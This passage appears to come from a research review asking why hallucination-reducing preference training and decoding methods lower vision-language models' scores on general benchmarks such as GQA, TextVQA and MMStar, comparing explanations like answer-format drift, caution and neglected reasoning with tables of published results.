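A drift toward fuller answers explains other results less well. LLaVA-OneVision lost points on both GQA and LLaVA-Bench, and this drift cannot account for both losses. Sun and colleagues' plain reinforcement learning made answers longer and lowered the MMBench score by 3.2 points, even though MMBench's matching step should handle longer answers.

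Scores that Ko and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B allow another check. TextVQA requires short written answers and ScienceQA is multiple choice. The table shows changes in percentage points from the untrained model:

| Method | Changes the weights | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | yes | +2.9 | −1.5 |
| POVID | yes | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| CLIP-DPO, which ranks answers with CLIP | yes | +0.8 | −1.8 |
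| RLAIF-V | yes | +1.4 | −3.1 |
| Topic-Overwrite | yes | +0.3 | −2.9 |
| Ko and colleagues' plain DPO | yes | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| VCD | no | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| DoLa | no | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| OPERA | no | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The first five methods all raised ScienceQA scores and lowered TextVQA scores, as a change in format would. But VCD and DoLa, which only change how the model selects words during generation, produced the same pattern, and plain DPO did not lower TextVQA scores. The pattern can therefore occur without training on descriptions, and differences in how each group ran the tests could also contribute to it.

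Rescoring the same answers more leniently could show whether a lower score reflects a change of format or a loss of ability. No published study appears to have done this for vision-language models before and after hallucination-focused preference training.

It would be worth doing because automatic scoring can mark acceptable answers wrong. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) examined 400 answers that scored low under strict matching, although at least four of five people judged each one correct. Some of the questions had several reasonable answers. The 400 were selected for this disagreement, so they do not show how common it is. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) also warns that answers marked wrong can include acceptable ones in an unexpected form. *MemLens* (2026), a memory benchmark, rejected string matching partly because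 models often surround a correct answer with several sentences of explanation.

Lenient scoring also makes mistakes. *CHIRP* (2025) checked automatic judges on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to samples of GQA and TextVQA questions. A language model judged 80% of the short answers and 82% of the long ones correctly, and combining it with a vision-language model raised the figure to 88%. Such a judge could probably show whether most of a 17-point loss on GQA came from the form of the answers, but it would be less useful for a two-point loss.

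### More cautious answers

Hallucination-focused training rewards a model for leaving out doubtful details. If the model becomes more cautious in general, it might answer "no" more often or give vaguer answers, and lose points on questions it could have answered correctly.

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) report a small change of this kind in *Beyond Seeing*. After standard DPO on about 8,400 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right slightly more often when it said an object was present (90.6% of the time, up from 89.9%), but it recognized fewer of the objects that were there (78.1%, down from 79.1%). The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.9% to 25.2%, and coverage fell from 51.7% to 49.9%. They did not run a general benchmark.

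However, caution does not explain the largest GQA loss. Qiu and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5-7B model lost 16.7 points after DPO, even though it mentioned more of the objects in each image than before.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, studied caution without any training. They tested six methods on three 7B models. The methods reduce hallucination during decoding, when the model picks its words, and leave the weights unchanged, so the models could not have forgotten anything. The MMStar score still fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and model.

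Ten of the 13 falls were 1.5 points or less, which is within the range of chance on 1,500 questions. The largest were on InstructBLIP:

| Method | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.2% | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| VCD | 43.1% | 54.3% | 28.5% |
| M3ID | 46.2% | 51.1% | 30.8% |
| CAAC | 34.4% | 51.6% | 29.9% |
| CEI | 29.4% | 51.8% | 28.3% |
| AGLA | 35.1% | 54.0% | 33.8% |
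| AFTER | 27.6% | 51.9% | 33.1% |

These results show that MMStar scores can fall without forgetting, but not that caution is the reason. CEI and AFTER made InstructBLIP's descriptions about equally cautious, yet its MMStar score fell by 3.7 points with CEI and rose by 1.1 with AFTER. VCD lowered the MMStar score by 3.5 points even though the descriptions contained more hallucinations. Fazli and colleagues present caution as a pattern in the scores and make no claim about the mechanism.

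A decoding method need not lower general scores. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) adjust the model's internal state only when its attention to the image drops below a threshold. They report less hallucination and equal or better results on MME, MMBench, MMMU and LLaVA-Bench.

Fazli and colleagues limit their conclusions to decoding methods, and there is good reason not to extend them to DPO. Most decoding methods intervene while the model is answering an MMStar question, whereas DPO on descriptions can affect that answer only through what the model learned in training. That training could cause both forgetting and caution at the same time.

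### Answers that change faster than the reasoning

Some newer models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained such models with OPA-DPO and measured the reasoning and the final answer separately. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew faster in the final answer than in the reasoning.

They then trained on pairs that differed only in the final answer. This reduced hallucination about as much as training on complete responses, so differences in reasoning seem to have contributed little to DPO. After OPA-DPO, hallucinations remained more common in the reasoning than in the answers, and the answer was free of them whenever the reasoning was.

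Their method, RC-DPO, adds a term that keeps the chosen answer a_w fixed and changes the reasoning that precedes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)}\right)$$

Here x is the image and question, and c_w is sound reasoning. Kong and colleagues make the damaged reasoning c_l by deleting the 20% of words that depend most on the image. The term trains the model to assign the answer a higher probability after sound reasoning than after damaged reasoning.

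If neglected reasoning caused the losses on general benchmarks, tests that take several steps should suffer most. The scores for MM-Eureka-7B, one of the reasoning models, show no sign of this:

| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | VMCBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,595.8 | 706.8 | 80.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 1,539.5 | 708.9 | 80.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 1,557.1 | 702.9 | 81.4 |
| RC-DPO | 1,613.0 | 718.9 | 81.6 |

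RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO lowered scores on MME perception but barely changed scores on MME cognition, which should fall if a model's reasoning gets worse. On the mathematics questions in VMCBench, which combines questions from many existing tests in multiple-choice form, OPA-DPO's score rose slightly, from 73.3 to 73.8. More than half of OPA-DPO's loss on MME perception came from text reading, a subtask with only 40 questions.

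RC-DPO had the best totals, but it also includes a round of supervised training, and Kong and colleagues did not report general scores without the reasoning term. The explanation also cannot apply to LLaVA-1.5's losses on GQA, because there the model answers in a word or phrase without writing any reasoning first.
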